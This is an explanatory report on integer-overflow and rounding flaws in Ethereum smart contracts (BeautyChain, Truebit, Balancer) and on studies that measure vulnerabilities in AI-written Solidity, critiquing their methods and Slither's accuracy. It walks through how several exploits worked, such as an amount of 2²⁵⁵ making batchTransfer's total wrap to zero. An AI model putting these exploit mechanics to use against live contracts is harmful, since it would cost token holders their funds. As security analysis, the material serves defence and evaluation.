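With WEMIX, the result would have depended on how closely the test followed what the team actually did. If the tester had upgraded the contracts and then repeated the set-up, as the team presumably intended, the count would have reached two and the stranger's call would have failed. The danger came from skipping the second set-up. Parity could likewise have closed the hole in its library by calling initWallet once, as 3esmit advised. Reviewers can't tell from source code, whether a person or a model wrote it, that somebody later made the necessary call. To find out, a tester has to check who owns the deployed contract.

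## Unchecked arithmetic in BeautyChain, 2018, and Truebit, 2026

Solidity's standard integer has 256 bits, so it holds whole numbers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, which has 78 digits. Users choose many of the numbers that go into a contract's calculations, and they can choose ones large enough to push a result past that limit. A programmer could easily overlook this, because no currency needs numbers that large. When a result passes the limit, unchecked arithmetic wraps around, which OWASP compares to a car's odometer going from 999999 to 000000.

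### BeautyChain's multiplication

BeautyChain's token, BEC, traded on several exchanges. Its contract followed ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens on Ethereum, but added a function, batchTransfer, that sent the same amount to several recipients at once. On 22 April 2018 someone exploited a flaw in this function to create a vast number of tokens. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as *CVE-2018-10299* (2018).

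The function first multiplied the number of recipients by the amount for each, to get the total. It then checked that the sender could afford the total, subtracted the total from the sender's balance and added the amount to each recipient's. Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, explain that the multiplication had no overflow check. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵:

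$$2 \times 2^{255} = 2^{256} \equiv 0 \pmod{2^{256}}$$

The total came to zero, so even a sender with no tokens had enough to cover it. The contract took nothing from the sender and credited each recipient with 2²⁵⁵ units. With eight-bit numbers, which can't exceed 255, two payments of 128 would also add up to zero.

According to *Security Vulnerabilities in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025), the attack produced about 10⁵⁸ tokens and the price fell to zero almost at once. (2²⁵⁵ is nearly 6 × 10⁷⁶, but token contracts usually count in units of 10⁻¹⁸ of a token, which accounts for the difference.)

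The programmer probably knew about overflow, because in the code that Bobadilla and colleagues reproduce, the lines that debit the sender and credit the recipients use checked subtraction and addition. Only the multiplication is unchecked. At the time, programmers had to ask for a check on each operation, and omitting this one was enough to make the contract exploitable.

Other projects had the same flaw because they had copied the function. *Smart contracts, stupid humans* (Gerard, 2018) reports that the security company PeckShield found more than a dozen vulnerable tokens. Two days after the BeautyChain attack, PeckShield reported a similar flaw in SmartMesh and several other tokens, where a payment and a fee added up to exactly 2²⁵⁶. CoinDesk's *Crypto Exchanges Pause Services Over Contract Bugs* (2018) reported that a number of exchanges suspended ERC-20 tokens in response. A close copy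 of batchTransfer written by a language model, with the plain multiplication, would be unusually good evidence for the origin claim.

Bobadilla and colleagues give BeautyChain's loss as about $900 million, a figure from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reconstructed attacks. The attacker can't have made nearly that much from a token whose price collapsed immediately, so the figure is probably the token's market value before the attack. This also affects the study's headline total of $1.07 billion in losses across 28 attacks, since roughly 97% of it comes from BeautyChain and SmartMesh.

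### Forty-four thousand uneventful calls

The flawed contract would pass a functional test of batchTransfer that sends 10 tokens to each of two recipients and confirms that the sender has 20 fewer. *EASYFLOW* (2018), which presents a tool for detecting overflow, notes that overflow happens only with special inputs, which traditional testing is poor at finding.

Bobadilla and colleagues have more direct evidence. They added one line to BeautyChain's function that stops it if the amount is greater than the largest integer it can store divided by the number of recipients. For two recipients that limit is 2²⁵⁵ − 1, one less than the attacker's amount. They reran the transactions that had used the function before the attack, on a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time. The new line changed none of the 43,951 that they could reproduce faithfully. They set aside one more that had originally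 run out of gas. None of the 43,951 had triggered the overflow because nobody had entered a large enough number, so this long record of normal use, which developers often take as a sign of safety, was not evidence that the code was safe.

### What Solidity 0.8.0 changed

In October 2020, the Solidity Team told programmers in *Solidity 0.8.x Preview* (2020) that they would no longer need SafeMath, a library of checked arithmetic. The new version came out on 16 December. According to the team's *Solidity 0.8.0 Release Announcement* (2020), the compiler now checks addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentiation by default. This check would have stopped BeautyChain's function at the multiplication.

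The compiler does this by inserting instructions. *A Guide on Performing Arithmetic Checks in the EVM* shows the ones it used for addition before version 0.8.16. To add x and y, the contract first tests whether x is greater than the maximum minus y, and stops if it is. Because the compiler inserts these instructions when it translates the source code, the release did not protect contracts already on the blockchain.

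The Solidity Team said it lets programmers switch the check off in blocks marked "unchecked" because this saves gas and because some calculations, such as cryptographic routines, need numbers to wrap around. The keyword affects only the lines inside the block, so a function called from there keeps its own checks.

*An Empirical Study of Gas Optimization Practices in Solidity Smart Contracts* (Salzano, Martino and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 changes that developers of open-source projects had described as saving gas. It found 48 uses of unchecked arithmetic, making it the fourth most common of 36 techniques. The sample can't show how common the `unchecked` keyword is in Solidity generally, because it contains only changes meant to save gas. The 48 uses also aren't a count of flaws, because some checks are unnecessary. For example, a loop that pays 50 recipients counts from 0 to 50, so checking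 at each step that the counter hasn't passed 2²⁵⁶ − 1 wastes money.

Other unchecked blocks are safe only because of a line elsewhere in the code. A function might confirm that a customer has enough tokens and then subtract the payment without checking for underflow. This works until someone moves or deletes the confirmation. A language model trained on many such examples could reproduce the block and leave out the line that made it safe, particularly if the prompt asks for low fees.

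### What the check doesn't cover

The table shows five calculations with eight-bit numbers. Ethereum's *Solidity Documentation* (2026) gives the rules behind them.

| Calculation | Exact result | By default since 0.8.0 | In an unchecked block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 + 100 | 300 | Error | 44 |
| Convert 300 from a larger type to eight bits | 300 | 44 | 44 |
| Shift 200 left by one place, which doubles it | 400 | 144 | 144 |
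| 7 ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 ÷ 0 | Undefined | Error | Error |

The second row is a narrowing conversion, which moves a number into a smaller type and discards the digits that don't fit. The Solidity Team left these conversions unchecked because it thought programmers might not expect a check. Suppose a lending contract correctly calculates a debt as a 256-bit number, then stores it as a 128-bit number to save space. The contract would record a debt of exactly 2¹²⁸ units as zero.

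The default overflow checks also don't apply to inline assembly, low-level instructions that a programmer can write inside a Solidity function. Ethereum's documentation warns that assembly bypasses several safety features and recommends it only for tasks that need it. Salzano and colleagues found assembly in only a small fraction of the files they examined, but a recurring reason for using it was to skip the overflow checks.

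Division can give a wrong answer without overflowing. Solidity doesn't fully support fractions, so contracts use whole numbers and drop the remainder. For example, 7 ÷ 2 gives 3, which is a valid eight-bit number. The order of operations can then change the answer, so 7 ÷ 2 × 2 gives 6, while 7 × 2 ÷ 2 gives 7.

### Truebit's old contract

Truebit, a project for checking computations done outside the blockchain, sold its TRU token through a contract that calculated the price of each order. On 8 January 2026 an attacker placed an extremely large order, and the calculation overflowed. According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, the attacker got the tokens for nothing and exchanged them for 8,535 ether in the same transaction. CertiK valued this at about $26.6 million and Rekt's *Truebit* at $26.2 million, a difference that the choice of exchange rate could explain. A second attacker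 took about $224,000 more. Rekt reported that the token's price fell from $0.16 to $0.000000018.

Truebit's mistake closely resembles BeautyChain's. In both cases, the contract calculated what a user owed, the result wrapped to zero or close to it, and the user still received the full amount of tokens. CertiK attributes Truebit's flaw to a Solidity version older than 0.8.0.

Behnke describes the contract as five years old, so it went live in about 2021. Solidity 0.8.0 was probably already available by then, but Truebit's developers had used an older compiler. Researchers who sort contracts by date alone would therefore risk assuming that this one had the overflow checks introduced in 0.8.0.

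Truebit had not published the contract's source code, which made the flaw harder for honest reviewers to find. But anyone could read the bytecode on the blockchain, and the attacker evidently did not need the source.

DL News placed the Truebit attack among several recent attacks on older financial contracts, which their developers often no longer maintain. It said programmers wrote these contracts when fewer of them knew about critical weaknesses. That may be true of some of the others, but it doesn't explain Truebit very well, because overflow had been notorious since April 2018. A simpler explanation is that a known mistake got through and nobody went back to look for it. DL News also reported that some developers suspect attackers of using AI to find such contracts.

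### Balancer's rounding

Balancer runs trading pools that each hold several tokens and price them by formula. On 3 November 2025 attackers drained some of the pools in its second version. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, estimate the loss at more than $120 million. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts it at $128.64 million across six networks in under half an hour. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) adds that about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

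The cause was rounding. Suppose a pool sells a token for two-thirds of a unit of another currency, and the code rounds the total price down to a whole unit. Someone who buys a million tokens owes 666,666.67 units and pays 666,666, so the pool loses almost nothing. Someone who buys one token owes 0.67 units and pays nothing. The error is less than one unit in both cases, but in the second it is the entire price. An attacker who can repeat a small trade many times, or make the pool calculate with very small numbers, can make a substantial profit from these errors.

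Balancer's pools scaled amounts up before calculating and down again afterwards. BlockSec attributes the loss to inconsistent rounding between the two steps, which distorted the price of the tokens that represent shares in a pool. Barda and colleagues describe how the attacker repeatedly used combinations of trades to push that price down, profiting each time.

The traditional advice is to round in the protocol's favour, which in the example means charging 1 for a bill of 0.67. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues that this rule is no longer enough to catch edge cases. One difficulty is that the same rounding can help either side, depending on how the contract uses the number next. If a contract rounds 3.9 down to 3 and then multiplies it by 10, the result falls from 39 to 30. If it divides 100 by the rounded number instead, the result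 rises from about 25.6 to more than 33. Rounding down everywhere may seem cautious, but some of those steps will favour the customer.

Overflow is easier for a compiler to handle than bad rounding because a number's type defines its limit but not when rounding is wrong. To catch bad rounding, a compiler would need information about who is paying whom. In that respect, bad rounding is more like a missing access check than like overflow.

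OpenZeppelin had audited earlier versions of Balancer's code, before Balancer introduced the flaw. GMX and Parity had also introduced their flaws in later changes to existing code.

### Credit for the compiler

If a study finds very little overflow in new AI-written contracts, the compiler's overflow checks may be the reason. BeautyChain's function used plain multiplication, but it would be safe from this attack if someone adapted it to current syntax and compiled it today. The same line written by a model would also show no overflow, even though the line contains no safeguard.

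The result therefore depends on the compiler version, which the source code doesn't always reveal. A Solidity file begins with a line that states which versions may compile it, and the line can allow a wide range. The first example in Ethereum's documentation accepts everything from 0.4.16 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. If a model puts such a range on a contract with a risky multiplication, one research team could correctly report an overflow after compiling it with 0.7.6, while another could correctly report none after using 0.8.0. Researchers need to record the version they used.

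A model deserves some credit if it limits its code to Solidity 0.8.0 or later without being told to, since Truebit's developers apparently didn't. If the prompt specified the version, or the testers compiled everything with the latest release, the low count of unchecked-arithmetic bugs is weak evidence about the model. Cases where the model itself turned the check off, used assembly or converted to a smaller type are better evidence.

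Compiler updates may also have affected other weaknesses. *An Empirical Study of Impact of Solidity Compiler Updates on Vulnerabilities* (2023) analysed 503,572 deployed contracts and reported that the rate of "unchecked calls", where code ignores the failure of an external call, fell by 22.04% with version 0.8. The study attributes the drop to the compiler, but contracts for newer versions were also written later, when programmers had more published advice to draw on.

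Compiler settings can also affect unchecked arithmetic. *Solsmith* (2025), which describes a program that generates random Solidity code to test the compiler, reports a defect in how the compiler handled one kind of unchecked addition. Under the standard settings, the number wrapped to zero as intended. With the viaIR option, which generates the bytecode by a different route, the compiler reported an overflow error instead. The defect is obscure and errs on the safe side, but it could make the same test give different results under the two settings.

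### What a fair arithmetic test would cover

Published proposals cover most of what such a test would need, but no single one would have caught all three failures. For overflow, the obvious step is to test values at the edge of the range, as *EASYFLOW*'s criticism of ordinary testing implies. These tests remain useful with a current compiler because they also reach unchecked blocks, assembly and conversions.

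*Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) proposes checking after each operation that all holders' balances still add up to the token's total supply. This finds tokens created from nothing, whatever the cause, so the tester doesn't have to guess which line is faulty. The paper demonstrates the check on BeautyChain and also checks for overflow in the sum itself. This second check is essential because the attack added exactly 2²⁵⁶ units to the balances, so a 256-bit sum would wrap around to the correct total supply.

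The check on total supply would probably have missed the Truebit exploit, because tokens issued through a contract's normal sales function usually count towards the supply. The totals would have matched even though the buyer had paid nothing for the tokens, which was the actual fault. The check wouldn't detect a badly priced share in a Balancer pool either.

For rounding, Trail of Bits recommends that developers document their invariants, the properties that must always hold, and maintain fuzz suites, which run the code on many generated inputs to find violations. In the pool example, one invariant might be that nobody can get a token for free. A fuzz suite that included orders for a single token would soon find the problem. Testing a model for rounding errors also requires a task that involves division, because a simple token contract only adds and subtracts and gives the model no opportunity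 to round incorrectly.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested invariants against real attacks by writing a guard for each of 28 exploited contracts. They confirmed that each guard stopped both a reconstruction of the attack and the original transaction, and replayed the contract's earlier history to see whether normal use still worked. Of the 108,637 replayed transactions, 98.3% had the same result. They left out 25 other attacks for which they had failed to write a working guard, so the perfect score against the 28 is less impressive than it looks. Only two of the 28 guards concerned arithmetic, and both were for the overflows of April 2018.

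A newly generated contract has no history to replay, so the second half of this procedure isn't available for it. Somebody also has to write the invariants. Bobadilla and colleagues ran three existing tools that generate invariants automatically, and together the tools recovered 2 of the 28.

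## A 2026 study of 1,033 AI-written contracts

In a February 2026 study, Do and colleagues tried to measure how often language models make the three kinds of mistake that human programmers made in The DAO, Parity and BeautyChain. They had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,033 contracts, then checked the code with Slither. It flagged 47.4% of GPT's contracts, 53.2% of Gemini's and more than 75% of Sonnet's.

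Those percentages are a poor guide to how many of the contracts an attacker could exploit, because four-fifths of the findings were low-severity and the study did not test whether any were exploitable. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure used, since Sonnet has the most findings per contract but the fewest per line of code.

### How the study made its contracts

The researchers chose 52 vulnerable contracts from OWASP, the SWC Registry and SmartBugs, a research collection of flawed contracts. Fifteen had access control flaws, nine had reentrancy and six had arithmetic errors. GPT-4.1 described each contract's purpose and what its functions did, without instructions on how to write the code. GPT-5-mini then reworded the descriptions as a junior developer might, avoiding any sign of security awareness. This produced 34 prompts.

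The researchers gave each prompt to the three models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They started a new project for each request and sent no follow-up questions or corrections. Ten runs of 34 prompts on three models should give 1,020 contracts, 13 fewer than the study reports. Its line counts imply 354 contracts from GPT, 364 from Gemini and 315 from Sonnet, so some requests must have produced no contract and others more than one.

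Because the prompts were based on vulnerable contracts, a prompt could include the vulnerability as a requirement. One of the original contracts pays refunds to a list of addresses and cancels all the payments if any one fails, so a single recipient that refuses its refund can block everyone else's. The prompt based on this contract includes the instruction to "revert the transaction if any refund transfer fails", so a model that follows it will reproduce the flaw regardless of its training data.

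Access checks probably have a similar problem. If a function in the original contract wrongly lets anyone change the owner, an accurate description of that function won't mention a restriction, so the model has to add one without being told to. The problem affects reentrancy less because reentrancy depends on the order of steps inside a function, such as whether it sends funds before updating its records, and the prompts generally left that order to the model.

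The sample also leans towards tasks that people are known to get wrong, so the percentages don't estimate how often Slither would flag AI-written contracts in general. The study had no human baseline.

The paper also names the models it tested inconsistently. OpenAI's model appears as GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 in different places, and Anthropic's appears as both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The main description of the experiment uses GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

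### What Slither flagged

Slither also comments on style and on ways to save gas. Do and colleagues excluded those comments, which left 1,090 findings.

| Type of finding | GPT | Gemini | Sonnet | Total | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 48 | 71 | 138 | 257 | 23.6% |
| Access control | 10 | 16 | 70 | 96 | 8.8% |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 13 | 27 | 41 | 3.8% |
| Five other named types | 59 | 79 | 94 | 232 | 21.3% |
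| "Others" | 114 | 115 | 235 | 464 | 42.6% |
| All | 232 | 294 | 564 | 1,090 | 100% |

Reentrancy, access control and arithmetic together account for 36% of the findings. Reentrancy is by far the largest named type, but the miscellaneous group is larger. The paper's text says that the three models had about the same number of access control findings, but its table lists 70 for Sonnet, 16 for Gemini and 10 for GPT.

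Some or all of the 41 arithmetic findings may be rounding problems rather than overflows, because Slither also warns about code that divides before it multiplies. *Light and shadows of smart contract development with LLMs* (Napoli, Romani and colleagues, 2026) lists this warning among Slither's medium-severity findings.

The study counted a contract as vulnerable if it had at least one finding of low severity or above. This threshold matters because 868 of the 1,090 findings were low severity, 141 were medium and only 81 were high. Even if each high-severity finding was in a different contract, fewer than 8% of the contracts had one, so the paper's conclusion that high-severity vulnerabilities "remain common" is overstated.

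The threshold also makes it risky to compare these rates with those from other studies. SolEval counts only high-risk findings with high confidence. Under that rule, the rate for this whole sample would be at most 8%, instead of 47% to 75%.

### Counting by contract or by line

Given the same prompts, GPT wrote contracts averaging 33 lines, Gemini 59 and Sonnet 222. The rates below are the study's counts divided by the number of contracts or lines.

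| | GPT | Gemini | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per contract | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 19.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| High-severity findings per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Reentrancy findings per 1,000 lines | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Access control findings per 1,000 lines | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic findings per 1,000 lines | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sonnet goes from worst to best of the three models when findings are counted per line of code. The reversal holds for reentrancy but not for access control, where the three models have similar rates, or for arithmetic, where GPT has the lowest rate, although that result rests on a single finding.

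Do and colleagues looked at length too. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts, which estimated that

$$\log(\text{expected findings}) = a + 0.00146 \times \text{lines}$$

where *a* is a constant. An extra 100 lines adds 0.146 to the logarithm, which multiplies the expected number of findings by about 1.16. The paper rounds this to a 15% increase.

That slope explains only part of the gap between the models. Sonnet's average contract was 189 lines longer than GPT's, so the formula predicts about 32% more findings per contract, but Sonnet had 2.7 times as many. Either Sonnet's code drew more warnings for reasons other than length, or the formula describes the effect of length badly.

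Dividing findings by lines of code has the opposite fault, because it assumes that twice as much code should have twice as many findings. Sonnet wrote 6.7 times as many lines per contract as GPT and had 2.7 times as many findings. But a faulty withdrawal function might take ten lines whether the rest of the contract has 20 lines or 200, and a model could lower its rate per line by adding harmless code. Sonnet's lower rate per line is therefore weak evidence that it writes safer code.

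For someone about to deploy a contract, the rate per contract is more relevant, since an attacker may need only one flaw. But this rate favours models that implement less of what the prompt requests. None of GPT's contracts was longer than 81 lines, even though some prompts asked for financial services and marketplaces. The researchers didn't run functional tests, so some of GPT's short contracts may have had few findings because they left out much of the requested functionality.

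The high-severity findings are better evidence in Sonnet's favour. Sonnet had 16, compared with 24 for GPT and 41 for Gemini, although it wrote about six times as much code as GPT. It had the fewest in total, per contract and per line of code. But it also had the most medium-severity findings, at 90, compared with 34 for GPT and 17 for Gemini.

These differences are less certain than a sample of 1,033 suggests, because each model answered the same 34 prompts about ten times. If one prompt reliably led Gemini to write code that Slither flags as high severity, that prompt alone could account for about ten of Gemini's 41 findings. More prompts with fewer repeats would have better shown how the models behave on new tasks.

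### What a reentrancy warning is worth

Slither has five checks for reentrancy, according to Ressi, Spanò and colleagues (2026) in *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs*, and some cover fairly harmless effects. One concerns events, the log entries a contract writes for outside software to read. A callback at the wrong moment can put them in the wrong order. This might confuse a program that relies on the log, but it doesn't by itself take money from the contract. DeepSource's *Reentrancy vulnerabilities leading to out-of-order Events* classes it as a minor issue.

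Auditors sometimes dismiss such warnings. CodeHawks' *Check* (2023) is an auditing contest entry that largely repeated two of Slither's reentrancy warnings, the one about events and another that Slither labels "benign". The judge rejected it as "Vague generalities".

Napoli and colleagues list reentrancy that could let an attacker withdraw too much ether among Slither's high-severity findings. Do and colleagues don't give the severity of their reentrancy findings separately, but they report only 81 high-severity findings of any type. At least 176 of the 257 reentrancy findings, or 68%, were therefore rated below high severity. For Sonnet, the figure is at least 122 of 138.

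A warning about stolen ether can also be wrong. Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2025), in *Validating Solidity Code Defects using Symbolic and Concrete Execution*, give the example of a small bank contract that Slither flagged because it pays a depositor before setting the balance to zero. But the contract pays with Solidity's "transfer" instruction, which, like "send", leaves the recipient too little gas to call back. (The example does have another bug. A second deposit overwrites the record of the first, so a customer who deposits 10 ether and then 5 can withdraw only 5. An ordinary functional test would catch that.)

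*Slither* (2019), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that 10.9% of Slither's reentrancy warnings were wrong, the lowest rate of the four tools compared. Ressi and colleagues found that 12% were wrong on 432 contracts, most of them written for old versions of Solidity, and 29% on 143 short examples written for version 0.8. They designed those examples to be difficult, so the rate of false warnings may be lower on ordinary new code.

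*Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* (2025) reports a better result, with Slither catching all 23 vulnerable contracts in a test set and wrongly flagging only 2 of 23 safe ones. However, the test counted just three of Slither's reentrancy checks, leaving out those for events and benign effects. Slither's documentation, *Public Detectors*, gives a confidence rating for each check, which a study could use to discard lower-confidence warnings, but Do and colleagues sorted their findings by severity alone.

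The share of warnings that are wrong depends on how common the flaw is, so none of these error rates can simply be applied to AI-written code. Of the 432 contracts Ressi and colleagues checked, 120 were vulnerable to reentrancy. Slither caught about 114 of them and wrongly flagged about 16 of the 312 safe contracts, or 5%. Suppose Slither is equally accurate on 1,000 new contracts, of which only 10 are vulnerable. It would catch nine or ten of those and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990, so about five in six of its warnings would be wrong.

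*Turn the Rudder* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on a large scale. Five tools, not including Slither, were run on 139,424 distinct Ethereum contracts and flagged 21,212 for reentrancy. People then examined the flagged code by hand and found that 34 of the contracts had the flaw.

Reentrancy detection tools are even less reliable on complicated contracts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Detecting Reentrancy Vulnerabilities in Complex Smart Contracts*, tested eight existing tools on such contracts. The best had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, of 9.26%. The researchers attribute many of Slither's false alarms to the way it examines functions individually without fully tracking how they affect each other's data.

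The number of real vulnerabilities among the 257 reentrancy findings therefore depends on how often the three models write reentrant code, which the study was meant to measure. Exploit tests with a recipient that calls back would have settled many of the simpler cases. Checking the findings by hand was also feasible, since Zheng and colleagues' participants examined far more.

False alarms could make the flagged share too high for reentrancy, but it could be too low for other weaknesses, so the contracts weren't necessarily safer overall than the study suggests. Slither missed 18% of the vulnerable examples for version 0.8, and attackers use many methods that static analysers don't look for. Do and colleagues acknowledge that Slither cannot detect complex attacks that depend on market conditions.

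### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder

Reentrancy was also prominent in an earlier study of contracts written by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder, a Chinese coding model. Vella, Cinà and colleagues presented the study, *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, at a workshop in October 2025. The paper gives a total of 250 contracts, but its percentages imply about 250 from each model. The prompts described human-written contracts from GitHub that had not been selected for being vulnerable, which avoids one of the main problems with the 2026 study.

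At first, 55% of GPT-4's contracts and 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's failed to compile, partly because some imported outside code, which the prompt had prohibited. The researchers fixed the minor errors by hand, which cut the failure rates to 36% and 16%. Slither then found vulnerabilities in about 44% of GPT-4's compiled contracts and 69% of DeepSeek-Coder's. Those rates look close to the ones for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet, but the models and prompts were different, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

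Vella and colleagues also used Mythril, a tool that explores the paths through a compiled contract and works out which inputs would reach each one. Of Mythril's 194 findings, 117 (60%) were for reentrancy and 11 were for withdrawals that anyone could make, a kind of missing access check. Mythril reported no overflows, but the prompts had asked for Solidity 0.8, whose compiler checks for them.

Mythril uses a more elaborate method than Slither and correctly cleared the bank contract that pays with "transfer", but it isn't more accurate overall. In the tests by Ressi and colleagues, a third of its reentrancy warnings on the version 0.8 examples were wrong, a slightly larger share than Slither's. Mythril was also one of the five tools used to flag the 21,212 contracts.

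One of the study's examples appears to be a false alarm. DeepSeek-Coder wrote a game in which players buy "miners", and Slither warned that the code never sets the data for them. Unset numbers in Solidity default to zero, so Vella and colleagues conclude that someone might get a miner for nothing. But the code they print stops with an error if the price is zero. If the code really never sets the prices, nobody can buy a miner, which is a serious functional fault but prevents this theft.

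Napoli and colleagues show how much broken code can distort a comparison between models. In September 2024 they asked four models to turn legal agreements, such as mortgages and equipment rentals, into smart contracts, with 120 attempts per model. Slither reported 408 findings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 121 for Mistral Large. But Slither can only analyze code that compiles, and 106 of Claude's contracts compiled, compared with 36 of Mistral's. The findings per compiled contract were much closer, at 3.8 and 3.4. Some of Mistral's compiled contracts also did none of what the agreement required.

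Most of these findings were minor as well. The four models produced 312 contracts that compiled, with 15 high-severity findings among them. Napoli and colleagues think the flaws probably come from vulnerable contracts in the models' training data, but they didn't test this. Their study is therefore evidence that AI-written contracts contain these flaws, but not that training data is the cause.

### Models released in 2026

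Published rates of findings in AI-written Solidity appear to come from models released in 2025 or earlier, even in papers from 2026. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. It explicitly prompted them for secure code and reports security defects in the output of all three. But the manual check covered only five randomly chosen tasks, too few to give a useful rate.

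In *SmartEval*, Goel, Capponi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of 9,000 contracts, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They used the same model to audit each contract and sent the code back for revision if the audit reported a problem of medium severity or worse. In a smaller trial without the revision step, the share of contracts that compiled was 5.2 percentage points lower and the quality scores varied more than twice as much. Revision therefore made the output more reliable, but we would need exploit tests to know whether it also made the contracts harder to attack.

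The closest evidence on a 2026 model concerns repairs. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, on contracts from real attacks. The best combination of agent and model scored only 23.4% on patching them. This score doesn't show how often such a model would write flawed contracts, because a repair requires understanding someone else's code and fixing a flaw its developers missed, whereas an agent writing a simple contract can start with a safe design.

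Repeating the 1,033-contract experiment with newer models would be cheap, since Do and colleagues spent only $39 on it. Checking which findings are real would take more effort. Language models might help, but their accuracy varies widely. Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, confirmed an earlier result that GPT-4 catches most known flaws but raises many false alarms. OpenAI's later o3-mini had a precision of 96% on the 432 contracts that Ressi and colleagues used, compared with Slither's 88%. That figure may overstate o3-mini's precision, because the researchers had used its explanations to help correct the contracts' labels.

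## Functional tests and security measures side by side: SolEval, 2025

Do and colleagues counted Slither's warnings without testing whether the contracts worked, so a model could score well by leaving features out. For SolEval, Peng and colleagues had language models write 1,125 Solidity functions, ran functional tests on the results and checked them separately with Slither. The model that wrote the least working code also had the lowest vulnerability rate.

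### How SolEval works

Peng and colleagues took the functions from nine open-source repositories run by popular organisations such as OpenZeppelin. For each task, the model gets a description, the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs), the definitions the function needs from elsewhere in the repository, and another function as an example. The model's version replaces the original before the tests run.

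Five master's students wrote new descriptions of the functions, partly because the original comments were very likely in the models' training data. The functions are also public, so the training data may still include the answers.

The functional tests are fairly demanding. Peng and colleagues started with each project's own unit tests and added more until they covered every line and branch of the original functions. They also used fuzz tests, invariant tests and differential tests, which compare two versions of the same code. The vulnerability rate, by contrast, is based only on Slither's high-risk, high-confidence findings.

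### The weakest coder looks safest

| Model | Pass@1 | Compiled at first attempt | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.72% | 53.35% | 26.61% |
| GPT-4o | 12.96% | 47.04% | 21.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.18% | 38.04% | 34.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.08% | 6.37% | 10.59% |

The last model is a small "distilled" one, which DeepSeek trained on a much larger model's output. Only about 72 of its 1,125 functions compiled at the first attempt, and about 23 passed the tests. Those that compiled were probably among the simplest, with less that could go wrong.

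SolEval defines the vulnerability rate as a share of all functions, but the reported figures are probably shares of the functions that compiled, since Slither needs code that compiles. A rate of 10.59% across all 1,125 functions would mean 119 vulnerable functions, which is more than the small model compiled in one attempt.

If so, the published figures show that DeepSeek-V3 produced more working code without serious warnings than the small model did. Slither flagged 26.61% of the 53.35% that compiled, or 14.2% of all tasks. Even if every flagged function passed the tests, DeepSeek-V3 would still have working, unflagged functions for 21.72% − 14.2%, or about 7.5% of the tasks. The small model could have them for at most 2.08%. The same calculation gives GPT-4o between 2.8% and 13%, which overlaps with DeepSeek-V3's range of 7.5% to 21.7%, so the figures don't settle which of those two did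 better.

When Peng and colleagues compared gas costs, they guarded against a similar problem by counting only the functions that both models had got right. Otherwise, one model's total might have covered harder functions than the other's. They don't describe doing this for the vulnerability rate.

The small model is also an outlier. Across the other 13 models, the vulnerability rate ranges from 21.5% to 34% and has a correlation of about −0.1 with Pass@1, so how often a model's code worked barely predicted how often Slither flagged it. Some of the differences between models may not mean much, since DeepSeek-V3's own rate varied between 23.7% and 26.8% when the researchers changed how they chose the example and whether they supplied the surrounding definitions.

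These rates are surprisingly high for such a strict rule. In the 1,033-contract study, fewer than 8% of contracts could have had a high-severity finding of any kind. The tasks and models were different, but another possible reason is that Slither examines a whole contract, so some findings may concern the human-written code around the new function. A rate for the original functions would help to settle this, but the results table doesn't include one. (The 2026 work on SolAgent does compare AI-written code with human code.)

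### Newer results, with less about security

All four models in the table date from 2024 or the start of 2025, so their scores are out of date. The low pass rates may also reflect SolEval as much as the models. Even with ten attempts, the best models produced code that compiled for only about 60% of the tasks, and their results levelled off so close together that something in the set-up probably prevented code for the other tasks from compiling.

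GPT-4o-mini passed 7% of the tasks in SolEval but 92% of those in SolBench, another Solidity benchmark. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) introduced SolBench in *Towards Automated Smart Contract Generation*. It contains 28,825 functions from contracts on Ethereum. The model receives a function's comment and signature, along with some of the code that comes before it, and writes the body. GPT-4o-mini passed 39% of the tasks with no preceding code, and most of its failures came from using names that the contract didn't define. It passed 92% with up to 32,000 tokens of preceding code (a token is a short piece of text). GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, reached 97.19%.

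Chen and colleagues marked the answers by differential fuzzing, which runs the original function and the model's version on the same generated inputs and looks for any difference. SolBench does not measure security separately, and two features of its design make it a poor proxy for security.

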